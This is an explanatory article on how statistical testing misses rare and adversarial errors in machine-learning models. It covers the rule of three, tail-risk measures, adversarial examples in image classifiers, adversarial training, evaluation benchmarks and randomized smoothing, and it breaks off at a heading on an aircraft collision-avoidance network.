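# Why machine-learning models fail on small input changes and rare cases, and why test statistics miss it

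## What a test result says about errors, and what it leaves out

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, sometimes billions of them, until its outputs on the examples are mostly right. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, so developers can't check the model by reading them. They judge it mainly by testing it, which means running it on inputs whose correct answers they know, counting the mistakes and reporting a percentage.

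A model with high test accuracy can still fail badly on particular inputs. An image classifier that labels nearly every photograph correctly may mislabel one after a change too small for a person to see. Other errors occur without any alteration to the input, but so rarely that a test of ordinary size is unlikely to contain one. Reliability engineers, who assessed safety-critical software long before it included machine learning, estimate the probability of such errors. Much of the work in computer science instead involves searching for the single worst input or trying to prove that no bad input exists. A model can do well by one of these measures and very badly by the other.

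### Estimating an error rate from a sample

In use, a model meets some inputs often and others almost never. The probabilities with which the different inputs occur make up the *operating distribution* (reliability engineers say "operational profile"). For a classifier, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, define the error rate as the probability that the model misclassifies the next input, when that input arrives at random from the operating distribution:

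λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here Op(x) is the probability density of input x, and I(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. The integral adds up the probability of all the inputs the model gets wrong. Errors on common inputs therefore add a lot to λ, while an error on an input that turns up once in ten million uses adds almost nothing, however bad its consequences.

Nobody can evaluate this integral for a real model, since that would take the right answer for every possible input. But a tester can estimate it by drawing n inputs from the operating distribution, counting the errors, k, and dividing by n. This is *random testing*. If a model errs on 100 of 10,000 inputs, the estimate is 1%, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%. A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated tests. The tester doesn't need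 to know how the model works or how many parameters it has.

All of this assumes that the test inputs come from the operating distribution and that the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the probabilities for the next. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) points out that statistical testing takes the first assumption for granted. Such testing also needs a great many samples to support a confident claim of high reliability.

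Data from Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, illustrate how much the first assumption matters. They had three AI models read saved pages of the European Chemicals Agency and list the hazard statements for a substance. One model, the small open-weight Qwen2.5-VL-3B, made no mistakes in 20 runs on substances with a single hazard statement but failed in 30 of 70 runs on substances with two or more. Tunctürk and colleagues assumed that 80% of requests would be of the harder type, which puts the model's error rate at about 34%. If they had assumed 20%, the same 90 answers would have given about 9%. They acknowledge that the 80% was an assumption, and it was not based on a usage log.

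### When a test finds no errors

If the model gets all n inputs right, the estimated error rate k/n is zero, but that should not be taken as the true rate. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained to surgeons how to interpret such a result, using a rule the statistician Hanley published in 1983.

If the true error rate is p, one trial passes without error with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. Now find the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

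(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. At any higher rate, the probability of at least one error would be above 95%. This is the *rule of three*: after n independent trials without a failure, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The approximation is good above about 30 trials and tolerable even at 20, where it gives 15% and the exact value is 14%.

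Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole appendix and gall-bladder operations. No series contained a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the data were still compatible with a rate of 4 such injuries in 1,000 operations or, for the smallest series, 120 in 1,000.

The bound is an upper limit, so it makes a poor estimate. Drug regulators want companies to apply the rule to side effects that never appeared in the trials, but *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the result can be higher than the side effect's real frequency.

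The rule also gives the number of trials needed to support a claim. Showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 trials without an error, and showing a rate below 1 in a billion, the figure that aviation uses for catastrophic failures, takes three billion. A single error raises the numerator from 3 to about 4.7. A model whose true error rate equals the claimed one has only a 5% chance of getting through the required trials without an error. To have a 90% chance, its true rate must be about 28 times lower than the claimed one.

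The calculations so far treat each trial as independent evidence. In the chemical study, GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 90 runs, so the rule of three would put its error rate below 3.3%. But those runs covered only nine substances, ten times each. A model that reads a page correctly once will probably read it correctly again, so the repeats add little evidence about other pages. If they add none, n is 9 and the exact bound is 28%. Tunctürk and colleagues acknowledge this problem and put the effective size of their 267 usable runs somewhere between 9 and 267. When they redid their Bayesian analysis with the substance as the unit, the top of the range for GPT-5-mini rose from 3.6% to 33.5%. The nine substances were also an ad hoc selection, so strictly none of these numbers is a bound for chemicals in general.

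Dependence between trials can cause a worse problem than a smaller effective sample, because additional error-free trials can eventually reduce confidence. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor in a driverless car that decides, many times on each journey, whether to allow or stop the planned manoeuvre. Consecutive decisions concern almost the same scene, so independence holds "only approximate[ly], at best". They let the chance of an error depend on the previous outcome, gave the assessor some doubt about independence, and computed the lowest confidence in an error rate below 1 in 100 that the assessor's assumptions allow. As error-free decisions accumulate, this confidence first rises, then falls towards zero. A good monitor produces a very long error-free run, but so can a monitor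 with an unacceptable error rate during a long stretch of easy conditions. The fall towards zero is largely due to the deliberately pessimistic method, and confidence would not fall that far for an assessor with firmer prior knowledge, but the error-free run would still be ambiguous.

### Mean, quantile, tail average and maximum

An error rate counts all errors equally, whether a misfiled holiday photo or a missed tumour. To distinguish them, testers assign each outcome a *loss*, a number for how bad it is, with 0 for a correct answer. They then need a way to summarise the losses. Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022) argue in *Quantile Risk Control* that the average loss is not enough in applications where the spread of the errors matters.

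Imagine all inputs lined up from the smallest loss to the largest, each taking up as much of the line as its probability.

- The *mean*, or expected loss, averages over the whole line.
- A *quantile* is the loss at one point on the line. The 99.9% quantile is the loss that 99.9% of inputs do not exceed. In finance its name is value at risk.
- *Conditional value at risk* averages the losses beyond such a point, for instance over the worst 0.1% of inputs.
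- The *maximum* is the far end of the line. For a stated set of inputs it is the *worst-case error*, and it does not depend on how improbable the worst input is.

Snell and colleagues write the first three as a single formula, ∫ ψ(p) F⁻¹(p) dp, where F⁻¹(p) is the loss at position p on the line and ψ(p) is the weight of that position. The mean gives every position weight 1. A quantile puts all the weight on one point, β. Conditional value at risk gives weight 1/(1 − β) to every position beyond β and none to the rest.

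Suppose model A errs on 1% of inputs, with a loss of 1 per error, and model B errs on 0.001% of inputs, with a loss of 1,000 per error. Model A's error rate is 1,000 times higher, but both models have the same average loss of 0.01 per input.

| Summary of the loss | Model A | Model B | Model B in about 90% of tests of 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 99.9% quantile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
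| Average of the worst 0.1% | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1,000 | 0 |

The two models have the same mean error. B has the lower error at the 99.9% quantile, but its average error over the worst 0.1% of cases is ten times higher than A's. Over the worst 1%, both models average 1. A tester who uses conditional value at risk, the average over the worst cases, still has to choose the percentage, and that choice can change the ranking.

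On a test of 10,000 inputs, model A makes about 100 errors, and its sample mean is close to its expected loss of 0.01. Model B has the same expected loss, but it errs on only one input in 100,000, with a loss of 1,000 per error. It makes no errors on the test with probability (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. In most of the remaining tests it makes exactly one, and the sample mean is 1,000/10,000 = 0.1, ten times too high. B's sample mean can't be 0.01 on a test of this size, because it is either 0 or at least 0.1. After a test with no errors, the rule of three still gives 95% confidence that B's error rate is below 0.03%. A tester who knew the loss per error could conclude that the expected loss is below 0.3, thirty times the true value, but without that figure they could not bound the expected loss.

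Of the four summaries, quantiles are the easiest to estimate from a sample. By the same arithmetic as in the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that at most 3/n of all inputs have a loss above the largest one in a test of n inputs. For 10,000 test inputs, that is 0.03%. This limits how often losses exceed the largest one in the test, but not how large they can be.

A sample can bound the true mean loss only if the size or spread of the losses is restricted. Otherwise, an error could be rare enough to be absent from the sample and large enough to dominate the mean. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that Snell and colleagues use as their starting point, shows with confidence 1 − δ that the true mean is at most the sample mean plus √(ln(1/δ)/2n). For 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, this margin is 0.012, which is small enough to be useful for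 model A. If losses can reach 1,000, the margin grows to about 12, which is too large to be useful for model B, whose expected loss is 0.01. Sharper inequalities exist, but they also require some restriction on the losses.

Conditional value at risk has the same difficulty to a greater degree, because it averages only the losses in the tail. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent method for bounding it. The method sorts the n observed losses and uses them to divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 intervals. If future inputs come from the same distribution and no losses are tied, every way of dividing a batch of them among the intervals is equally probable. The method then replaces each future loss with the upper end of its interval, computes the tail average for every division, and takes a high percentile of the results as the bound.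 The last interval runs from the largest observed loss to the largest possible loss, which the user has to supply. In the paper's experiments, the loss was the share of items that a model missed, such as tumour pixels in a scan, so it could not exceed 1. The method came closer to the target risk than older ones in these experiments, by up to 78.64%. For a loss like model B's, the assumed maximum would largely determine the bound.

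Kishida (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, uses a different kind of outside knowledge, the mean and covariance of the inputs. Her method bounds the tail average over every input distribution with that mean and covariance, including heavy-tailed ones. Users don't have to guess the shape of the tail, but they usually estimate the mean and covariance from data, and Kishida advises them to allow for error in those estimates.

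The largest loss in a test is a lower bound on the maximum loss, since the tester may never have drawn the worst input. A sample alone cannot give an upper bound. *Tail extrapolation* fits a curve to the most extreme observations and extends it to estimate errors rarer than any in the data.

### Searching for errors, and proving their absence

A tester who wants to know a model's worst-case error can use optimisation to search for it instead of sampling inputs at random. This *targeted search* starts from an input or set of conditions, changes it in a direction that increases the model's error, and repeats. It can find in minutes an error that random testing would almost never find. Because any error it finds is real, the largest one is a lower bound on the worst-case error. A search that finds no errors is only weak evidence that there are none, because a better search might have found one.

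The search must limit how far an input can change, because a large enough change also changes the right answer. A photograph of a dog, changed far enough, becomes a photograph of a cat, and the model would be right to call it a cat. The *perturbation set* contains the changes that a test allows, for example a shift of every pixel by at most a stated amount ε. An *adversarial example* is an input on which the model errs because someone deliberately searched the perturbation set for a change that would cause an error. For images, measurements on real datasets cited by Dong and colleagues suggest that such changes leave the right answer the same, because pictures of different classes lie at least six times as far apart as the shifts that these tests usually allow.

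*Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. It has no sampling error, and a rare input counts as much as a common one. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised, lists practical drawbacks: the proofs are very hard to scale to large systems, they need assumptions about the environment, and some properties that people understand cannot be put into a formula. "The model recognises pedestrians in fog" would be one such property.

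Researchers disagree about whether anyone needs to know the worst case. Dong and colleagues think that establishing whether a bad input exists is neither necessary nor realistic. They argue that every application tolerates some risk, so it is more useful to measure the proportion of inputs in a region on which the model fails. Some participants at the workshop worried that designing for exaggerated worst cases makes a system overcautious and therefore less safe. These arguments seem right for errors that arise by chance, but they are wrong when someone chooses the inputs deliberately. If a model fails on one input in a trillion and an attacker can find that input, the attacker succeeds every time, however small the proportion of failures is.

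### Four ways a statistical summary can fail

The errors may be too rare to sample, as with model B. Collecting more data helps only up to a point, because the number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the error rate the tester wants to show. Driverless cars and language models are used across millions of miles or conversations, so an error that no test contained will eventually occur.

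A test's error rate applies to the distribution of inputs in that test. An opponent who studies the model and then chooses its inputs creates a new distribution, which may consist entirely of inputs the model gets wrong. People have attacked both image classifiers and Go programs in this way.

The operating distribution may also change without anyone intending harm. If users started asking about more complicated substances, Qwen's error rate on hazard statements would rise from 9% to 34% with no change to the model. A new region, a different season or a software update can have the same effect on a driving system or a military target recogniser. Salako and Muhammad restrict their basic results to the periods between significant changes, and point to extended models for carrying evidence across such changes.

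Finally, failures may not be independent. This can happen when a model is run repeatedly on the same page, or when engineers rely on several components to catch each other's mistakes. Two components that each fail once in 1,000 uses fail together once in a million uses if their failures are independent, but once in 1,000 if all their failures have a shared cause. Failure from a shared cause is called *common-cause failure*. It is a concern for machine learning because models from different companies often share training data and, within one system, receive the same prompt and source documents. Tunctürk and colleagues show that a majority vote among three models can never be more reliable than the best model if the other two share all of its failures. Identical copies also share failures. In a fleet of cars that run the same software, every car is liable to make the same mistake in the same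 situation.

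## Image classifiers: errors that random noise almost never finds

An image classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers, usually three colour values for each pixel. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013) took pictures that a network classified correctly and used optimisation to look for the smallest change to those numbers that would produce a wrong label. They found a tiny one for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. In one demonstration, they made AlexNet, a leading network of the time, label a series of photographs "ostrich". The changes averaged 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, and a person could hardly see them.

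Random noise caused far fewer errors than changes chosen to cause them. One small network for reading handwritten digits misread every digit after such chosen changes, which averaged 0.058 per pixel. It made no errors under random noise of 0.1, and it misread only 5% of digits under noise of 0.3, about five times the size of the chosen changes.

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that are hard to find by sampling at random around an image. They suggested that the pockets might be so densely scattered that one lies near almost every image, but acknowledged that they didn't know how common the pockets were. Later work found a simpler geometry than scattered pockets.

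### How many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, began with a linear classifier. It multiplies each input value xᵢ by a fixed weight wᵢ, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. If someone changes the inputs by η₁, η₂ and so on, the total changes by

w·η = w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ

Suppose an attacker can change each input by at most ε. To raise the total as much as possible, the attacker adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative weight. Each of these changes raises the total, and together they increase it by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights and n is the number of inputs.

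Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by ε. About half the terms are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel. If the weights are all the same size, the total typically moves by only εm√n, its standard deviation. The chosen change moves the total √n times as far as the random one, even though both change each input by the same amount.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 input values. Suppose a classifier multiplies each value by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results, a total above zero means "dog", and a photograph of a dog scores 3. If an attacker shifts every value by one brightness step, 1/255, in the worst direction, the total falls by 5.9 to −2.9 and the label changes. If each value instead moves one step up or down at random, the total typically changes by 0.015. The worst-case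 change is about 388 times larger, which is the square root of the number of inputs. Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability that random shifts lower the total by the 3 needed to change the label below 1 in 10⁸⁰⁰⁰. No feasible amount of random testing would find this error, but an attacker who knows the weights can find it with one calculation. Real weights differ in size, which reduces the ratio somewhat, for example to about 310 if they follow a normal distribution.

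Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the common designs come close, because near-linear functions are easier to train. They tested this with an attack that is exact for a linear classifier with two classes. It uses the *gradient* of the training loss J, which gives, for each input value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Their *fast gradient sign method* shifts every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

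η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

With ε = 0.25, a deep network got 89.4% of the altered handwritten digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%, although a person could still read them easily. A shift of 0.007 changed how GoogLeNet, a photograph classifier, labelled a picture. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of a method that needs so little computation as evidence for the linear explanation.

### From an error rate in noise to the nearest error

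*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) connected the distance to the nearest error with the error rate under random noise, which a tester can measure. Distance here means straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the input values.

Suppose that a flat boundary passes near an image, and that the classifier errs on everything beyond it. The region of errors is then a *half-space*. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across, and that part follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. If the boundary is at distance d, the noise crosses it with probability μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below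 t. Solving for d gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noise vector has length σ√n, or about 39 for the 224 by 224 image, which is about 170 times the distance to the nearest error. A change of length 0.23 spread evenly over all the values alters each by less than a sixth of one brightness step. In three dimensions, the same noise would typically have a length of about 0.17, so the nearest error would be further away than a typical noisy copy.

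The distance to the nearest error grows very slowly as the error rate falls. At one error in a billion noisy copies, it is only 0.60. By the rule of three, a tester would need three billion error-free copies to show a rate that low. Assuming a flat boundary, the tester would then know only that the nearest error was at least 0.60 away.

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on real networks, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, a much larger set of bigger photographs. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then ran a targeted search for the nearest error. Most of the distances were close to the prediction. For a picture of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a distance of 0.246 to the nearest poodle error, and the search found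 one at 0.189, while the noisy copies were about 31 away. But a search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so an estimate based on the error rate for a single wrong label can greatly overestimate the distance to the nearest error.

A curved boundary wouldn't move the typical noisy image further from an error. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, among all error regions with the same probability under the noise, a half-space, which has a flat boundary, leaves that image furthest from an error. So for any network with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy images lie within 0.23 of an error. The theorem applies to the noisy images, not to the clean original, for which Ford and colleagues relied on their measurements.

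### Rival explanations for the errors

The half-space formula takes the error rate in noise as given. Researchers disagree about why accurate networks make these errors in the first place.

One view is that adversarial examples are ordinary test errors, and that high-dimensional geometry puts such errors close to almost every input. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task that they could analyse exactly in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*). They trained a network on 50 million points to tell a sphere of radius 1 from a sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The network made no errors on 20 million test points, so by the rule of three its error rate was below 1.5 in 10 million. Yet a targeted search that never left the sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points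 on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that no other model could do much better at the same error rate. If a model errs on a fraction μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. With 500 dimensions and one error in 10 million, this limit is 0.23. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so a cap around one pole that holds even a tiny fraction of the surface must extend most of the way to the equator. This brings the cap close to most points on the sphere.

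In the same study, Gilmer and colleagues showed how training can create such errors. They started a simpler network at a solution that made no errors, then trained it in the ordinary way to reduce average loss. The average loss on test data fell, but the worst-case loss rose rapidly, and after 1,000 steps a search could find adversarial examples. The same design had reached a perfect solution when given an unlimited supply of training points, so the errors were avoidable for this task.

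But photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows that a robust classifier can exist when the inputs of each class are concentrated in a small region. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep-learning theory, concludes that the sphere argument alone probably doesn't explain adversarial examples in practice.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) look for the cause of these errors in the data. They define a *feature* as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is *useful* if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, meaning it tends to point to the right class. It is *robust* if this average stays above zero even when an attacker changes each image within the perturbation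 set to make y·f as low as possible. A useful feature that fails this condition is *non-robust*. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use any pattern that helps predict the label, including fine patterns that no person would notice. An attacker can then reverse those fine patterns without visibly changing the image.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took each CIFAR-10 training picture, chose a target class at random, and searched for a tiny change that made an ordinary network assign the picture to that class. For example, they might alter a picture of a dog until the network classified it as a cat, then store the altered picture with the label "cat". Most of the labels in the resulting set look wrong to a person. A new network trained only on this set classified 63.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly. Training on the original set gave 95.3%, and guessing would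 give about 10%. The tiny changes toward "cat" must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats.

The new network might still have learned from faint traces of visible features. In a second version of the experiment, Ilyas and colleagues labelled every image in each class as a fixed other class. They labelled every dog as a cat, for instance, so a network that relied on visible features would consistently give the wrong answer. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was still 43.7%.

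They also built a training set that kept mainly the features used by a robust network, and reported that ordinary training on it produced good robustness. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated this experiment with less success. Their network was 2.0% accurate when an attacker could shift each value by up to 8/255, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly against attacks. They attribute the gap to non-robust features that remained in the filtered data.

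Crawford and colleagues also found adversarial examples that do not depend on such features. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether a change that fooled the original also altered the copies' answers. If it didn't, they called the error an *adversarial bug*, meaning a fault of that particular network. A sizeable share of the errors from very small changes were bugs, while larger changes mostly exploited features in the data. After a random flip, crop, rotation or colour change, about 86% of the examples built to fool only one network went back to the correct label, whereas about 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong label.

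These explanations are compatible, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that non-robust features need not be the only cause. But the explanations suggest different remedies. If ordinary test error is the cause, a sufficiently accurate model would also be robust. The training objective has to change if the cause is non-robust features, because training for accuracy encourages the network to use patterns that an attacker can reverse.

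### Projected gradient search and adversarial training

The fast gradient sign method takes one large step, which works less well where a network is strongly curved. The standard search, *projected gradient descent* or PGD, takes many small ones. When each value may change by at most ε, it works as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point in its perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every input value.
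3. Shift each value by a small step, such as ε/10, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Move any value that is now more than ε from its original back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from the second step, perhaps 100 times, and keep the image with the highest loss.

Other perturbation sets need a different projection. In the spheres experiment, Gilmer and colleagues rescaled the point after each step to return it to the sphere. PGD can stop at a bad image that is not the worst one in the set. Finding the nearest error exactly is intractable in general, although formal verification can do so for small networks.

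*Adversarial training* uses the same search to improve the network. Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training reduces the average of the worst loss around each image:

minimise over θ the average of max L(x + δ, y), with the maximum taken over all δ in the perturbation set

The developer runs PGD against the current network to alter each image in a batch, then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images, which keep their original labels. PGD has to run again for the next batch because the network has changed and the old attacks may no longer be the worst ones. With ten PGD steps per batch, each update takes roughly eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training.

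Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a version with their one-step attack, giving altered images half the weight in the loss. The network's error rate on one-step attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. For comparison, they trained networks on images with random noise of the same maximum size, and those networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the attacked images. Random noise almost never points in a harmful direction, so the network has little to learn from it.

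Adversarial training protects mainly against the changes it includes, and Ford and colleagues note that networks trained this way remain sensitive to slightly larger ones. Large changes are much harder to defend against. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), CIFAR-10 networks trained with PGD had 46.95% accuracy under attack when the limit on the change to each pixel value was 8/255, and 11.48% when it was 32/255. Adversarial training can also make other errors more common. Ford and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network classified 55.3% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly after a severe change of contrast, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary network.

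### Why published defences failed, and current scores

Researchers have proposed many other defences, and most failed against stronger attacks. In 2019 Ford and colleagues wrote that hundreds of papers on defences had appeared since the discovery of adversarial examples. They knew of only one whose robustness figures a third party had confirmed, a paper on adversarial training with PGD.

A common reason is *gradient masking*, in which the defence makes the gradient useless to the search without removing the errors. For example, a defence might round every colour value to one of eight levels before classification. A very small change to a value usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. A tester who runs only PGD will report high robustness. But an attacker can still find the errors by computing the gradient as if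 the rounding step weren't there, or by using a search that needs no gradient.

Existing attacks had failed against defensive distillation, which trains one network on the outputs of another, but new attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that it gave only limited protection. Athalye and colleagues later broke seven defences from a single conference in 2018, according to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of this literature. Ford and colleagues found that a set of defences now known to be ineffective hadn't improved accuracy in Gaussian noise either. Noise tests need no gradient, so they would have been an easy way to get a warning. But a lack of improvement in noise doesn't prove that a defence is ineffective, because one adversarially trained digit network resisted small chosen changes without doing better in noise.

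Croce and Hein combined four attacks into *AutoAttack* to make evaluations harder for weak defences to pass. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD, one looks for the nearest wrong label, and one uses no gradients. The tester has no settings to choose. According to Talluri, they applied it to more than 50 defended models, and measured accuracy fell in all but one case, often by over 10 percentage points. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by a standard evaluation of this kind. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes AutoAttack as "widely considered as the most reliable evaluation benchmark".

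In *VanillaBench* (2026), robust CIFAR-10 models classified between 27% and 64% of pictures correctly under AutoAttack with shifts of up to 8/255, and between 82% and 94% without an attack. On ImageNet, with shifts of up to 4/255, the range under attack was 26% to 64%. These ranges cover only the models in the comparison, so the best score on the full leaderboard may be higher. Robustness also reduced accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images by 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points compared with ordinary networks of the same design.

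Even the best CIFAR-10 model in this comparison failed on at least 36% of pictures when an attacker could make changes of this size. The true rate may be higher because AutoAttack searches for changes that cause errors and can miss some. Talluri reports that a newer attack by Guo and colleagues was more effective than AutoAttack against 16 of 20 defended models.

### Randomized smoothing: a guarantee from sampling

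Sampling can give a worst-case guarantee if the defender changes the classifier so that its answer depends on a probability. Talluri credits the method, *randomized smoothing*, to Cohen and colleagues, who published it in 2019. The smoothed classifier adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of many copies of an image, runs the original network on all of them and returns the most common label.

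Let p be the probability that the network labels a noisy copy "dog", and suppose that p is above one half. The smoothed classifier's most probable label is then "dog" for every image within straight-line distance

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

The formula is again the one for a half-space, with μ = 1 − p. When an attacker moves the image by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies also moves by r. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how far the probability of "dog" can fall. It falls most if a flat boundary, at right angles to the attacker's direction, separates the copies labelled "dog" from the rest. Even then, the new probability is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other shape of boundary gives a smaller fall, so the guarantee holds however irregular the network is. A more precise version uses q, an upper limit on the probability of the second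 most common label, and gives R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

Nobody knows p exactly, but random testing works well here because the tester generates the noise, so the samples are independent and come from exactly the right distribution. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the network labels all 10,000 noisy copies "dog". By the rule of three, p is at least 0.9997 with 95% confidence. Φ⁻¹(0.9997) is 3.43, so R is 1.72. No attacker can change the label by moving the image less than that, and the tester didn't have to search for the worst change. Rare errors among the noisy copies don't matter, because each one takes only one vote away from "dog".

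A radius of 1.72 is small for a large image. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, it allows each to shift by just over one brightness step. The ImageNet attacks in *VanillaBench* can shift every value by up to four steps, a distance of up to 6.1. Sampling a million copies, all given the same label, would raise the radius only to 2.26. A larger σ would raise it more, but the network would then have to recognise much noisier pictures. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with σ = 0.15, it classified 77.5% of noisy test pictures correctly, while an ordinary network reached 95% on clean ones.

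The method also takes a lot of computation, since each guarantee in this example requires 10,000 runs of the network. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and it means only that the label will stay the same, even if that label is wrong. This formula also does not give useful protection against changes such as rotation or fog, which can move an image a long way in straight-line distance without stopping a person from recognizing it.

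### Tolerating a small fraction of failures

Some researchers think worst-case robustness is the wrong goal for many applications. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two definitions. Adversarial robustness at an image is 1 if the classifier labels the image correctly under every change in the perturbation set, and 0 otherwise. *Probabilistic robustness* is the probability that the classifier labels the image correctly after a change drawn at random from a stated distribution. A tester might require this probability to be at least 99.9%, which allows errors on up to one random change in 1,000.

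The argument for probabilistic robustness is that sensor noise and vibration aren't chosen to exploit a network's weaknesses. If harmful changes are rare enough, the risk from them may be acceptable, as Dong and colleagues argued for reliability in general. Aiming for zero errors can also reduce accuracy on ordinary images, as it did for the models in *VanillaBench*. Robey's *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024) presents probabilistically robust learning as a way to balance average and worst-case performance.

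Probabilistic robustness is also easier to measure. When failures are too rare for plain random testing, a tester can use *multi-level splitting*, which breaks one small probability into several larger ones. The tester first estimates how often noise brings the classifier part of the way to an error, then starts new samples from those cases to see how often they get further. If each of nine stages has a probability of 1 in 10, the error has a probability of 1 in a billion, and the tester can estimate it without billions of samples.

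The two measures can give opposite results. Under random shifts of one brightness step, the linear classifier that scored a dog photograph at 3 has a probabilistic robustness above 1 − 10⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰, but its adversarial robustness is 0. The classifier is therefore safe on that photograph if the only danger is camera noise, but not if an attacker can alter the file.

Probabilistic robustness also depends on the distribution of changes, which testers rarely know. Wang and colleagues point out that the usual choices, Gaussian or uniform noise, are only illustrations. They propose using the lowest probabilistic robustness over a set of plausible distributions, and estimate it by optimising a mixture of Gaussian distributions to cause as many errors as possible. This minimum is never lower than adversarial robustness, and equals it if the set contains every distribution, including those that produce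 one particular change every time.

That extreme case is the one that matters for security, because an attacker can reuse a single successful change. Wang and colleagues apply probabilistic robustness to unsophisticated attackers who only try random noise, but an attacker who can run PGD isn't limited to that. A stricter tolerance doesn't solve the problem. By the half-space formula with σ = 0.1, a network that just meets a limit of 1% errors has an error 0.23 away, and one that just meets a limit of one in a billion has an error 0.60 away. The attacker may not need access to the network, since adversarial examples often work on other models too. Ford and colleagues want researchers to measure errors in noise much more often, but they also conclude that any such errors on corrupted images already mean a model is not secure.

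## An aircraft collision-avoidance network: replacing samples with proof

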